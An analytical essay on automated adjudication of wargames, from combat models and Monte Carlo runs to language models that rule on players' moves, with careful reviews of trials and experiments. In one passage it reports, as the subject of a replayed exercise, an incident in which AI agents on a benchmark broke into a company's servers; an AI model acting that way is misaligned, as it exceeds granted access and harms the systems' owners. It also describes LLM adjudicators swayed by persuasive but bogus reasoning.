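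He didn't think the model could predict a battle. He cites a thesis by T. R. Beall, who tested simple naval models against historical engagements. The models reproduced the important features when Beall supplied what had happened, including which ships fought, when they opened fire, what they aimed at and how often they hit. Without that information, no model could reproduce the battle, however detailed it was. Hit rates were often lower than anyone would have expected. A buyer who is told that a simulation reproduces a past battle should therefore ask whether its hit rates came from information available before the battle or from the battle itself.

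Institutions fight over such choices because budgets depend on them. *Strategic Force*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine account of a 1996 wargame, reports that the Air Force had complained for years that Tacwar, a model the Joint Staff used, undervalued airpower. The Air Force's own game used TAC Thunder instead. The Air Force may have been right, but a result from one side's preferred model won't persuade many people on the other side. Outsiders often can't check either model. Hanley cites a 1973 government audit that found only about 18 per cent of the military models it examined fit for another person or site to use.

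### Random draws and repeated runs

Hughes's equation always gives the same answer for the same inputs. *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005) develops a version with random outcomes. Suppose the defenders have a 75 per cent chance of stopping each of the sixteen missiles, instead of each of the four ships stopping exactly three. On average four missiles still get through, enough to disable two ships. But about a fifth of the time two or fewer get through, and about a fifth of the time six or more do. An admiral told only that the fleet will lose two ships would not know that it has about a one-in-five chance of losing three or four.

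Nobody can work out these chances by hand for a battle with many stages, so analysts use the Monte Carlo method, as they did with Carmonette. They run the battle many times with fresh random numbers and count the results. More runs give a more precise estimate. If an outcome has a 20 per cent chance, an estimate from 50 runs could easily fall anywhere from 9 to 31 per cent, while one from a thousand runs will usually fall between 17 and 23 per cent.

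Running a model a thousand times with the wrong interception rate gives a precise but wrong answer. Repetition is also pointless in a model that uses averages throughout, because every run is identical. Hanley says many campaign simulations work this way. In a game with human players, only one outcome can count, because the players have to respond to it. After the game, the analyst can still run the same moves many times to find out whether that outcome was typical or rare. If Blue took the bridge in only 30 of 1,000 runs, a staff shouldn't learn much from Blue taking it in the game.

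Repeated runs also help find mistakes. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, Chretien (2026) describes turning his board game about military supply into a program with help from an AI coding assistant. The first version measured supply lines in a straight line, so convoys crossed mountains as if they weren't there. The runs also turned up "ghost trucks" and stalemates that came from the code rather than from a supply problem. Some behaviour looked irrational until Chretien traced it to a shortage. He found the absurd results more useful than the tables of wins and losses. That seems right for a new model, since the win rates may reflect mistakes until someone has gone through the absurd results.

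### When extra troops lose the battle

Adding tanks to one side in a combat model can make that side do worse. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1991), by Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa of the research organisation RAND, showed that this can happen over wide ranges of inputs, even in a simple model. The paper traced the problem to rules that send reinforcements according to the state of the battle. With such rules, a tiny change at the start can lead to a very different battle, which is roughly what mathematicians mean by chaos. The paper also showed that larger and more complex models could have the same problem.

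A small example shows how this can happen. Blue attacks with 100 tanks. Every four tanks on either side knock out one enemy tank an hour. Red has another 45 tanks in reserve. At the start of each hour, Red calls them forward if Blue outnumbers it by three to two or more, and they arrive an hour later.

If Red starts with 66 tanks, Blue has more than a three-to-two advantage, so Red's reserve sets off immediately. After an hour, Red has 41 tanks and Blue has 83.5 (the model uses averages, so fractions are possible). The reserve then arrives and brings Red up to 86, which gives Red the larger force, and Red wins.

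If Red starts with four more tanks, 70 in total, it loses a battle it would otherwise have won, because it calls its reserve too late. Blue's initial advantage is slightly too small to trigger the call. After an hour, 45 Red tanks face 82.5 Blue ones, and Red calls the reserve. By the time it arrives, Red has only 24.4 tanks left. The reserve brings Red up to 69.4 tanks, still fewer than Blue's 71.25.

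A real commander might well make this mistake, so the result isn't necessarily a fault in the model. But a study of whether Red should buy four more tanks would conclude that the tanks do harm, when the harm comes from the rule about the reserve. Dewar and colleagues thought their findings had serious implications for models that analysts use to make comparisons. The case for automated adjudication is otherwise strongest for that use.

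Random draws can smooth out such jumps, but Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, showed that the effect depends heavily on where an analyst adds randomness and how much. In the tank example, random losses would blur the result without removing the cause, because Red makes its first decision before anyone has lost a tank. Varying the three-to-two threshold from run to run would do more, since the jump would no longer occur at one exact number. Changing the starting forces in small steps also helps, because an analyst who tries only 66 and 70 tanks will miss the jump between them.

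### Automating the players as well

The reserve rule in the tank example is a very small artificial commander. In the 1980s, RAND tried to build much larger ones. In 1979, the Pentagon had asked for a new approach to analyzing nuclear strategy because it had concluded that American analysis was often shallow. RAND responded with the Rand Strategy Assessment Center, which began work in April 1980. Davis and Winnefeld describe the center in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (1983).

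A program called Red Agent made the Soviet Union's decisions, and Blue Agent made those of the United States. Scenario Agent decided what other countries did, such as whether they let a superpower use their bases. Force Agent, the adjudicator, tracked forces around the world and calculated the results of combat. RAND's test exercises began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended in intercontinental nuclear war.

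The agents followed rules that RAND's researchers wrote from expert opinion. Because the experts disagreed about how the Soviet leadership would behave, the researchers planned several Soviet agents, called Ivan 1, Ivan 2 and so on, and several American agents called Sam. Before choosing a move, an agent was to play a smaller game inside the main one to predict its opponent's response. It might use the wrong Ivan or Sam in this smaller game and so make a realistic mistake. Davis and Winnefeld thought such mistakes were crucial to understanding how a war escalates.

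They were unusually frank about what nobody could model. For unconventional warfare and attacks on command systems, Force Agent could use "scripted models", in which an expert wrote down a plausible effect. They preferred this to a complex model known to give silly answers. A referee does much the same when she guesses and tells everyone so, except that the expert has to guess before the game.

Analysts could step in at any move to correct a fault or overrule an agent. Usually they had little need to, and explored a question by changing the inputs and running the game again. Bennett and Davis (1984) report in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that people could also take over any player's role. A game in which no one does so falls outside NATO's definition of a wargame, and Davis and Winnefeld doubted that "war gaming" was the right name for the method.

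They accepted that the agents could be no better than their rules. Having several Ivans at least made the experts' disagreement visible, whereas a single referee would probably have settled it privately. But nobody could check which Ivan resembled the Soviet leaders, so the system could show what followed from each assumption but not which one to believe. According to Hanley, the Pentagon left RAND's artificial-intelligence features out of the simulations it later adopted.

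### Global 21 and WarMatrix

Large games today automate less than their publicity might suggest. Global 21 was the largest wargame in the Naval War College's history, with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, published in November 2026, call modelling and simulation "the heartbeat of the adjudication process". The new simulation tools, a suite called Virtual Wizard, were used fairly narrowly, to help decide whether each side could find, fix and track some of the other's surface ships. Adjudicators could still respond to events while the simulation ran.

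Compton and Mroszczyk were already willing in 2025 to give computers this kind of physics problem. They and Sampson report that Virtual Wizard made the detection results more faithful, but they don't compare its rulings with those of a human team on the same contacts, so it is hard to say how much the results improved.

The drawbacks are clearer. Virtual Wizard needed exact positions, courses, speeds and numbers of missiles, which players commanding whole fleets don't normally specify. It also needed people to make decisions while it was running, when players would normally be waiting for the next move. The organisers therefore had a few players serve as "Battle Watch" officers, who followed the fighting minute by minute and made tactical decisions within their orders. This gave the players some control over how their plans unfolded, but analysts then had to work out which decisions came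 from the commanders and which from the Battle Watch.

Staffing was another difficulty. An engineer who can configure a simulation may not notice that its output makes no military sense, and a naval officer who does notice may not know which input to change. The game needed both, along with secure computers and rooms for them, so automated adjudication can require more staff than the human refereeing it was meant to replace. Compton and colleagues conclude that automated adjudication is worth the expense when a game's questions depend on results that a human team can't credibly produce, but that it shouldn't be the default otherwise.

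The US Air Force first used its WarMatrix system in GE 26, a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. Its announcement, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), reports that more than 150 participants completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the war. WarMatrix connects existing models and data and uses AI to speed up the analysis. The Air Force emphasises that WarMatrix keeps human judgment central to adjudication.

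The U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* briefing slides advertise "100% Engagement Adjudication" with outcomes from AFSIM. Even if AFSIM resolves every engagement, people could still decide what the results mean for the campaign. The "100%" describes how much the program covers, not how often it is right. It presumably applies only to engagements the system can already represent, since the slides list logistics, submarine warfare and land warfare among the main areas of development on a schedule that runs to 2032.

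The Air Force also claims that WarMatrix cut the time to develop wargames and operational plans, which real headquarters also use, by 70 to 80 per cent. The baseline is unclear. According to the slides, older games took 12 to 18 months to execute, while an Air Force official quoted in Heckmann (2026) said they generally took six months to a year to develop. Faster preparation would be valuable in either case, but it is not evidence about the quality of the rulings.

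According to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026), the Air Force said in late 2025 that it wanted simulations that run up to 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 24-hour move would take less than nine seconds. That would be excellent for Monte Carlo runs but would do little to reduce the time staff spend on orders and reports in a live game.

### Signs of trouble during play

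Players are often the first to notice a bad ruling, because they have just lost something. *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication* (Yanoschik, 2011) gives examples of errors, such as a pistol bullet that destroys a tank or a bridge that stops traffic it ought to carry. When designers connect two simulations, an aircraft in one may see troops in the other who can't see it. The paper also describes a 496-participant Army experiment whose log includes a helicopter that crashed because its operator had left the desk during a tornado warning.

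But players also complain about good rulings. In another experiment, a Blue player wanted 15 men restored because an enemy soldier had "appeared out of nowhere" and shot them. The soldier had spent about four hours creeping into the position, and Blue had failed to notice. When a loss seems implausible, controllers should therefore check the record before changing anything. Yanoschik's staff had players fill in a form with the simulation time, the units involved and the correction they wanted, and the controllers then checked the player's account with both sides.

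If the ruling was wrong, correcting it also takes care. Suppose a minefield destroys four vehicles in a convoy when one or two would have been realistic. The controllers can restore two or three of them, but they have to decide how much fuel and ammunition to give back, and they should be consistent from one case to the next. Restoring units can also distort the data. If ten tanks are lost, the controllers restore four and the enemy destroys those four again, the simulation may record fourteen kills among ten tanks.

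Frequent overrides are another kind of warning, and somebody should count them by cause. If most of them concern minefields, the staff can correct the mine data and rerun the affected turns, or let a referee rule on mines for the rest of the game. If the causes have little in common, the model probably doesn't suit the game, and the staff would do better to use it for advice and let a referee decide. An analyst comparing forces over many runs should instead correct the model and repeat all the runs, so that the same rules apply to each.

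The last sign is easy to miss because nothing looks wrong on the screen. Compton and colleagues warn that if a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to make each turn fit the hour, and that players may have to put their decisions into whatever form the software accepts. Staff can watch for this by listing the orders that players wanted to give but the software couldn't accept. If the list includes the decisions the game was meant to study, the designers need a different model or a referee. If the only problem is speed, they can often run the simulation many times before the game and give the adjudicator a table of the results. Looking up a result takes a few seconds, so each turn can be as long as the players need.

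## Letting a language model decide

The orders that combat software can't accept are often central to the game. A player may want to warn a neutral government in private, corrupt the enemy's supply database, or pretend that a second battalion is on its way. A designer can add a "warn" button, but other players will want to do things that have no button, and the effect of a warning depends on its wording, who delivers it and whether the last one was empty.

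Researchers mostly automated games that avoid this problem. If every move comes from a list, a program can search through the possible replies or improve by playing itself millions of times. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 papers on AI in wargames and sorts the games by how freely players can act and how freely the adjudicator can rule. Chess allows neither freedom. In the board game Diplomacy, players can negotiate freely, but they choose their moves from a short list and fixed rules determine the results. Meta's program Cicero matched strong human players in 2022, but nobody had to adjudicate its messages, only its moves. Researchers could not automate games that give both players and adjudicators freedom, such as matrix games and most seminar games, until language models came along.

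A language model can read a move that nobody foresaw and write a plausible result, even if it has never seen an example from that game. It has learnt from a great deal of writing about sieges, bluffs and ultimatums, but the usual outcomes in that writing only partly match those in real wars.

### One ruling, step by step

Suppose it is night at the bridge. The Blue player writes: "We jam the Red company's radios and drive twenty empty trucks, headlights on, towards the ford upstream. Loudspeakers tell the Red soldiers that a second battalion is crossing and that they have until dawn to go home. At first light we attack the bridge." The Red player, who hasn't seen this, orders the company to hold the bridge and send a patrol to the ford at midnight.

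The adjudicating program first needs a record of the situation, which it has to send to the language model for every ruling because the model doesn't retain earlier rulings by itself. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a system called Snow Globe that keeps a "history", an ordered list of text entries, each labelled with the participant it came from. In the bridge game, the entries might record that the Red company has a hundred men, that most of them come from the village behind them, and that Blue's jammer has fuel for two hours.

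The program then adds both players' moves and a set of instructions. Snow Globe gives the model short instructions to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" covering the next month, or whatever period the turn represents. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce riots and other events that no player had ordered. Other systems add pages of rules and tables. Matlin and colleagues warn that a model told to be a "helpful assistant" may behave quite differently from one told to be a "skeptical critic". The instructions are effectively part of the rulebook, so rewriting them halfway through a game changes the rules.

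The model now writes its ruling. It might decide that the patrol sees headlights at the ford but doesn't get close enough to find the trucks empty, that jamming prevents it from reporting by radio, and that forty men slip away to the village before dawn. The model usually adds reasons, which give the players something to object to. But those reasons may not be what produced the ruling, a problem that Matlin and colleagues list among their safety concerns. An analyst can check by removing the jamming from the move and asking for a new ruling. If forty men still leave, the jamming had little effect on that part of the ruling.

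Next, the program adds the ruling to the record, and from then on the company has sixty men. If the ruling is vague, for example that "many" men left, the model may treat the company as eighty strong in one turn and thirty in the next.

Finally, the program tells each player what that player would know. Blue might learn only that fire from the bridge is lighter than expected. Red's headquarters might hear nothing until the jammer runs out of fuel. Snow Globe can keep a separate, incomplete history for each player. This is safer than giving the model the full record and instructing it to withhold some of it, because the model might reveal the bluff by mentioning "empty trucks" in a report to Red.

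### When the model's story is the ruling

In the simplest design, the model judges alone, which is free adjudication with a program in place of the human referee. The bluff works because the model wrote a story in which it worked. If the program asks the model again, it may write that the patrol walks up to the trucks, finds them empty and tells everyone, so the company stays put. Both stories are plausible, and Blue cannot learn from either how likely the other was.

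Snow Globe was an early demonstration that a program could run an open-ended game this way from start to finish. Hogan and Brennen, of IQT Labs, set up a dispute over a province between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. Language models played both leaders, and a language model adjudicated. Each leader was either a "dove", told to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", told to pursue national aims even if this meant starting a war. The program ran twenty games for each of the three pairings, each game covering one year. Armed conflict broke out in one game between two doves, four between a dove and a hawk, and fourteen between two hawks.

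Hogan and Brennen took this as a sign of realism, though they warned against trusting the raw frequencies. The difference between one war and four could easily be chance, while a difference between one and fourteen is unlikely to be. But the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war, so the larger difference mainly shows that the system followed its instructions. It is weak evidence that the adjudicator understood what would happen in Azuristan. The achievement was that the system worked at all, and did so on a model small enough for a gaming laptop.

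Snow Globe also lets a person take over any player's role or the moderator's. *Lessons from Human-AI Teaming in War Games* (2025), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes games in which people played with or against Snow Globe's simulated characters. The first took place in April 2025.

Matlin and colleagues see more room for language models in strategic games, where both sides express their moves mostly in words, than in tactical and operational ones. They are probably right that the models are most useful there. But strategic games are also the ones for which nobody has good data, so a plausible ruling is hardest to tell from a correct one. The review found no standard way to evaluate such systems over a long game.

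### Setting odds for a die

In a second design, the model proposes the odds and a die decides. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, describes an exercise engine built like this. A player submits a move together with its chance of success, its advantages and drawbacks, and the effects it will have if it works. The engine's published rules turn the claimed chance into a target for a twenty-sided die:

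target = (100 − claimed percentage) / 5, rounded, + 1

Suppose Blue claims a 60 per cent chance that the bluff will scare off part of the company. The target on the twenty-sided die is 9, because twelve of its faces show 9 or higher. The engine adds one to the roll for each advantage and subtracts one for each drawback, up to a net change of three either way. Blue lists three advantages (the darkness, the jamming and the soldiers' families in the village) and one drawback (the Red patrol). The resulting bonus of two raises Blue's chance to 70 per cent. If the die shows 10, the total is 12 and the bluff works.

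So far the player has supplied all the judgment, and has an incentive to claim high odds and look for more advantages. A language model can correct for this by adjusting the rulebook's target or by setting its own. Epstein gives an example with the same claim, bonus and roll, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set its own target of 12 and did not apply the bonus, so the roll of 10 failed. This reduced the move's chance of success from 70 per cent under the rulebook to 45 per cent.

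If the model had only written a story, nobody would have seen that disagreement. When the model gives odds, a player can see them before the roll and dispute them, and an analyst can replay the turn with different odds. Epstein also found that both models he tested reversed themselves less often when they started from the rulebook's target. A player who describes a move persuasively can get better odds but can't determine the result, because a separate program rolls the die.

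The die only determines success or failure, however. Somebody still has to decide whether success means that ten men leave or the whole company does. Epstein's engine requires the player to state the effects before the roll. If the model fills them in afterward, it is again making much of the ruling.

The model in this design also has less information than a human referee would. Epstein's judges were given the scenario brief, the move, the established facts, the players' resources and their own earlier rulings. A referee who has watched the game all day might also know that the Red player has already fallen for two bluffs.

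### Turning words into simulation inputs

In a third design, the model only translates the player's words into inputs for a simulation, which computes the result. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a large research centre that works mostly for the US government, built GenWar Sim this way. GenWar Sim uses the AFSIM simulation, as does WarMatrix.

Language models are attractive because they can make simulations faster and easier to set up. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) reports that a team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up an AFSIM scenario. Kelly Diaz, one of the project's managers, said she still couldn't do anything in AFSIM after a week of training. With GenWar, a commander describes the plan in English and the model turns it into inputs within minutes. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming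 Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes the first version of GenWar, which had two Blue players and one Red, each a person or a language model.

In the bridge game, the translator would give the trucks a route, a speed and headlights, place the jammer and set its power, and start the patrol at midnight. The simulation would then calculate whether the jamming blocks the company's radios, when the patrol can first see the trucks, and how the dawn attack goes. A jammer with two hours of fuel would stop after two hours, however well the player writes.

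The simulation has no equation for whether frightened men believe a loudspeaker. Unless somebody adds a rule, the bluff fails and all hundred men are still at the bridge at dawn. The rule could make a company withdraw when it detects more than ten vehicles to its flank. If the language model writes that rule, it is still judging the bluff, but few players will think to check the rule.

Andrew Mara of APL told Breaking Defense that the simulation forces the AI to obey the laws of physics, so that it can't land sixteen aircraft on the moon. AFSIM rejects nonsensical inputs, but it can't detect sensible ones that the player didn't mean. If Blue writes "keep the trucks well back" and the translator puts them two kilometres from the ford when the player meant five, the simulation will run without error. The translator might also drop the loudspeakers without telling the player, because the simulation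 has no input for them. In a prototype pictured in AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, the Blue team confirms its orders before the simulation adjudicates them. This helps, provided that players see the actual inputs as well as a readable summary.

AFCEA reports that GenWar Sim returns results in about a minute, where older methods took months. Those older methods were detailed modelling studies, and Diaz says that they work at a much finer level of detail and that GenWar won't replace them. A fairer comparison for a live game would be the hour or two that referees usually get, and a minute is still much faster than that.

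Players who dislike a result can also rewind the game and try something else. This seems excellent for learning, but it is risky for analysis because a team that rewinds until its plan works has shown only that the plan can work.

APL also has a tool closer to the first design, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE). Chatbots in SAGE can play the officials around a table, the enemy's leaders and the neutral adjudicator. James Miller, an assistant director at APL, said in August 2025 that games with no people in them tend "to go off the rails", but he thought the odder results could still give people something to think about.

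A designer can combine these methods. For the bluff, it probably makes sense to use a simulation to determine what the patrol could see, a language model to propose the odds that the men believe the bluff, a die roll to settle whether they do, and a model to write up the result. Each part of the ruling can then be traced to one step and checked there.

### Two trials in November 2025

On 12 November 2025, officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College used a language model to adjudicate a wargame set in the Pacific. Two instructors and four students describe the day in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal in January 2026. The 32 student officers worked in two groups, each planning for a large joint force that had to break through a strong opponent's missile defences and reopen the sea lanes.

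The model ran on Vantage, the Army's data platform. Its context window, the most text it could take in at once, was about 128,000 tokens, or word fragments. The staff loaded this window with the scenario, military doctrine, descriptions of enemy forces, and tables giving the chance that a missile destroys its target. Language models are poor at reading maps (Hogan and Brennen had left out games that depend on exact positions), so the students laid a lettered and numbered grid over their map. They entered each order in a spreadsheet in a fixed format: phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose.

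After each turn the model returned 800 to 1,200 words, with a narrative, tables of losses, new positions, supply levels and intelligence discoveries. The officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking the output, and they repeatedly overrode the model. They raised the losses when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, and they stopped it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move.

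The planners whose plans were being tested made these corrections themselves. To their credit, most of the reported changes went against their own side, but it is still odd for a serious test to depend on the planners' honesty.

The groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand managed one or two. The wording suggests that nine is the total for both groups, in which case each played four or five turns and the gain was between twofold and fivefold. Each turn also included hundreds of random repetitions, but nobody made a new decision in any of them, so the nine turns were not equivalent to 900, contrary to Small Wars Journal's claim.

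The groups with AI reportedly identified 40 per cent more risks and alternative developments than the others. In the sixth turn the model flagged a fuel shortage at a forward base that the supply planners had missed. These are good results for a planning exercise, but the comparison covers only speed and the number of ideas. The article doesn't report how often the officers overrode the model, or how its rulings compared with those of experienced referees on the same moves.

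NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger ran an experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa on 28 November. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played and adjudicated the whole game with no people involved. The story was coherent, but the procedure failed in critical ways. In the second, people worked with the AI, which explained the rules well but followed them less well. For the third, the staff rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI then followed them much better and gave clearer rulings.

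The first phase came closest of these trials to adjudication without human intervention, and its result is a warning that a reader who sees only a coherent story may not notice that a unit has moved twice. NATO's announcement gives no error counts, though, and leaves unclear whether people in the later phases could override a ruling or only discuss it. The improvement in the third phase makes sense, since the army college also found that fixed formats and tables helped. But the staff had more practice by then, so it is hard to tell how much the new format contributed.

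Instructors kept more control at the US Army War College, whose Pacific Strategy game simulates a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to War Room, the college's online journal, the model compared the two teams' plans and recommended an outcome. When large battles broke out, the faculty decided who won and the model filled in the losses, such as 70 per cent of two landing brigades. Instructors removed details the model had made up and sometimes changed results so that students would have to deal with problems such as a disabled ship. This worked well for teaching, but the results are unsuitable as evidence of how landing brigades would fare in a real invasion.

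Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report a case of automation bias from a July 2025 game at the same college. A team asked a model for a plan, and after thirty minutes the players realised that the plan ignored limits on resources. One of them still defended it: "The machine said it was okay." The model only advised players in that game and did not adjudicate.

### Recognising a bad ruling

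Language models lose track of facts in long games. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the models in the War College's experiments had no reliable memory beyond their context window and were also unreliable at arithmetic and geography. Officers at the staff college had to re-establish the situation whenever a game outgrew the window. War on the Rocks warned in September 2026 that models confidently make things up over long contexts. At the bridge, a model might still have Red's radios silent at dawn, four hours after the jammer ran out of fuel, or return destroyed units to play. The usual remedy is to keep positions, losses and supplies in a table outside the model and have an ordinary program do the arithmetic.

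Confident wording can also win an action undeserved success. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as adjudicators of a horror role-playing game. The models had to decide whether an action was risky enough to need a die roll. Experienced human referees had already agreed on the right answers. The researchers worded each action in four ways without changing the facts.

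The average model skipped a necessary roll 3.6 per cent of the time when the player plainly stated the action, as in "I try to climb the wall". This rose to 9.6 per cent when the player claimed expertise, and to 17 per cent when the player offered a bogus reason, such as that rough bricks make the wall easy to climb. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 8 to 43 per cent. Newer models were often better, but GPT-5.5 still skipped about a fifth of necessary rolls when given a bogus reason. Almost all the errors favoured the player. The models demanded an unnecessary roll in fewer than one case in a thousand.

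The length of a move seems to matter less than expected. As Epstein notes, researchers have known for years that models tend to prefer longer answers when marking other models' work. But in the test by Chen and colleagues, Gemini's moves fooled the judges most often, although Claude's were about twice as long. This isn't conclusive, because each model wrote its own scenarios and Gemini's were harder.

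The War College's game is a subtler example of the problem. The instructors gave the model no criteria for deciding between two plans, so it generated its own: the balance of risk and decisiveness, coordination across land, sea, air and other domains, and cooperation with allies. The faculty noticed that these resembled the curriculum. They are reasonable criteria for marking an essay about a campaign, but a plan can score well on them and still contain a serious error, such as landing on the wrong beach.

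An organiser can test whether writing style affects the model's rulings by having someone rewrite a few moves in flat language, submitting both versions, and checking whether the ruling changes. Rewriting every move this way would reduce the problem, but it would ruin moves that depend on their exact wording, such as diplomatic warnings.

Inventions are harder to handle because the adjudicator is supposed to invent things. Hogan and Brennen call hallucination the key to open-ended games. The model may invent a thunderstorm over the bridge, but not an order that the Red player never gave. Hogan and Brennen list invented player plans among the most common faults they saw. Human controllers can make this mistake too, as when they launched the Soviet strike that the players had only drafted. With a language model, the mistake also goes into the record, and every later ruling treats it as a fact.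 If the model writes that Red mined the ford, Blue will send engineers to clear the mines. The record should therefore show whether each fact came from a player, the scenario or the model, and before the next turn begins, players should be able to strike out orders they didn't give.

The last failure is a game that goes the same way whatever the players do. In the crudest cases, the model repeats nearly the same text each turn, which Hogan and Brennen also saw. In less obvious cases, it keeps returning the game to the course that similar conflicts took in the past. A reader of the War Room article asked whether a model trained on history would have predicted the success of German armour in France in 1940, though many human umpires in 1939 would have got that wrong as well.

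Wilcox and Metcalf argue that language models can only extend patterns in the text they were trained on, while war requires guesses about things that have never happened. They cite an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack in which the model's output never mentioned Taiwan. But the scenario didn't mention Taiwan either, the students also forgot it, and the model was GPT-4o, which was already old. One such case can't show that all language models must fail in this way.

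An organiser can test a particular adjudicator for the problem more easily. They can submit the bluff at the bridge, then reset the game to the same evening and submit the opposite move, in which Blue withdraws five miles and announces a ceasefire. If Blue's battalion is fighting for the bridge at dawn in both versions, the model isn't adjudicating the players' moves.

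## Testing an automated adjudicator before relying on it

An organiser can't tell whether an adjudicator is reliable just by reading its rulings, since bad rulings can be as believable as good ones. She needs to know whether it rules the same way when it gets the same move twice, whether its errors lean in one direction, such as toward Blue or the attacker, and whether its rulings are right.

Statisticians call the first kind of error noise and the second bias. Suppose that bluffs like the one at the bridge really work half the time, and that players try 100 of them over several games. A noisy adjudicator might give one bluff a 30 per cent chance and the next a 70 per cent chance, but these errors mostly cancel out and about 50 bluffs succeed. A biased adjudicator might give every bluff a 60 per cent chance, so about 60 succeed, and running more games only makes the organiser more confident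 in the wrong number. Testing the biased adjudicator on the same bluff again won't reveal the error, because it will give the same 60 per cent each time.

It is harder to find out whether the rulings are right, because there is usually no real war to compare them with. Even if an army did drive twenty empty trucks to a ford at night, it would learn only whether the trick worked once, and one success could happen whether the chance was 30 per cent or 70 per cent. The organiser can still detect some biases without knowing the right answer. If the adjudicator gives a move better odds for Blue than for Red in the same circumstances, at least one of the two rulings is wrong.

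### Epstein's replay of 378 moves

In October 2026 Epstein published an experiment that mainly addresses the first question, using his exercise engine with its target numbers and twenty-sided die. The exercise was about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, made moves from a fixed script over six one-month turns. Epstein ran the exercise under three standards of evidence, with three sequences of die rolls for each, for a total of nine games of 42 moves, or 378 moves.

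He then had other adjudicators rule on the same moves, keeping the original die rolls so that any change in outcome came from the adjudicator. If he had rolled again, a move with a 50 per cent chance of success would have changed its outcome half the time even if the adjudicator had set the same odds.

Epstein compared four methods. In the rigid method, the rulebook's formula turned the player's claimed odds into a target without using a model. In the semi-rigid method, a language model started from the rulebook's numbers and could change them if it gave a reason. In the free method, the model set its own numbers. In the panel method, four models from different developers (Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6) ruled separately, and the median of their odds decided the outcome.

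In Epstein's example of a move with a claimed 60 per cent chance, a roll of 10 succeeds under the rulebook and fails when Gemini rules freely. He counts this as one changed outcome. The move succeeds on a 7 or higher under the rulebook and on a 12 or higher under Gemini, so the outcome changes only on rolls from 7 to 11. Those are five of the die's twenty faces, or 25 per cent, which equals the difference between the two chances of success, 70 and 45 per cent. If 15 per cent of outcomes change, the chance of success has therefore moved by roughly 15 percentage points on average.

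This table shows how many outcomes changed when a model ruled again on the same moves, and when the other model replaced it.

| Comparison | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

The first two rows give the noise floors, the share of outcomes that change when the same adjudicator rules again on the same moves. Both models were much steadier when they started from the rulebook's number, as Epstein expected before he had any data. Copying that number doesn't fully explain the steadiness, because Opus was steadier than Gemini even though it kept the rulebook's target in only 16 per cent of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with Gemini's 93 per cent.

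The greater consistency may come with a bias toward players who exaggerate. In this rulebook the starting number comes from the player's claim, whereas a traditional combat table doesn't depend on what the player says. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the correlation between the claims and Gemini's targets was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the claim completely determined the target. A player who exaggerates would probably get a better ruling from Gemini every time, so re-running the moves wouldn't reveal the bias.

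Replacing one model with the other changed more outcomes than re-running either of them, but noise explains most of the changes. If two models set the same odds on average, their outcomes would still differ about as often as outcomes differ between runs of the same model. This noise floor, averaged across the two models, was 4.4 per cent under semi-rigid adjudication and 14.7 per cent under free adjudication. The replacement therefore added about 3 percentage points in either case, and nine games are too few to confirm that increase.

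Under free adjudication, Opus passed 287 moves and Gemini passed 251, and they disagreed on 66. So Opus must have passed about 51 moves that Gemini failed, while Gemini passed about 15 that Opus failed. Noise alone should have split these disagreements roughly evenly. Under semi-rigid adjudication, Gemini passed more moves than Opus, 279 to 265. Epstein concludes that changing the adjudicator doesn't make the exercise easier or harder, which seems too strong for these two models under free adjudication. But many of the moves repeat the same text from one game to the next, so Opus's tendency to pass more moves there is less certain than the split of 51 to 15 suggests.

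The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279, so it must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Someone who checked only the success rate would have seen it rise from 72 to 74 per cent and might have assumed that little had changed.

Epstein also looked for an easy way to spot fragile rulings and didn't find one. He predicted that the result would differ from the rulebook's more often when the panel's members gave very different odds, but the correlation was only 0.02. The members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

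The experiment has serious limits. All nine games come from one exercise. The players were scripted and didn't react to changed rulings, so the experiment doesn't show how far a whole game would drift. The repeat runs took place six weeks after the originals, so some of the noise may come from providers updating the models in between. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that runs wargames and could profit if more people adopted these methods. He offers the records on request but hasn't released the engine.

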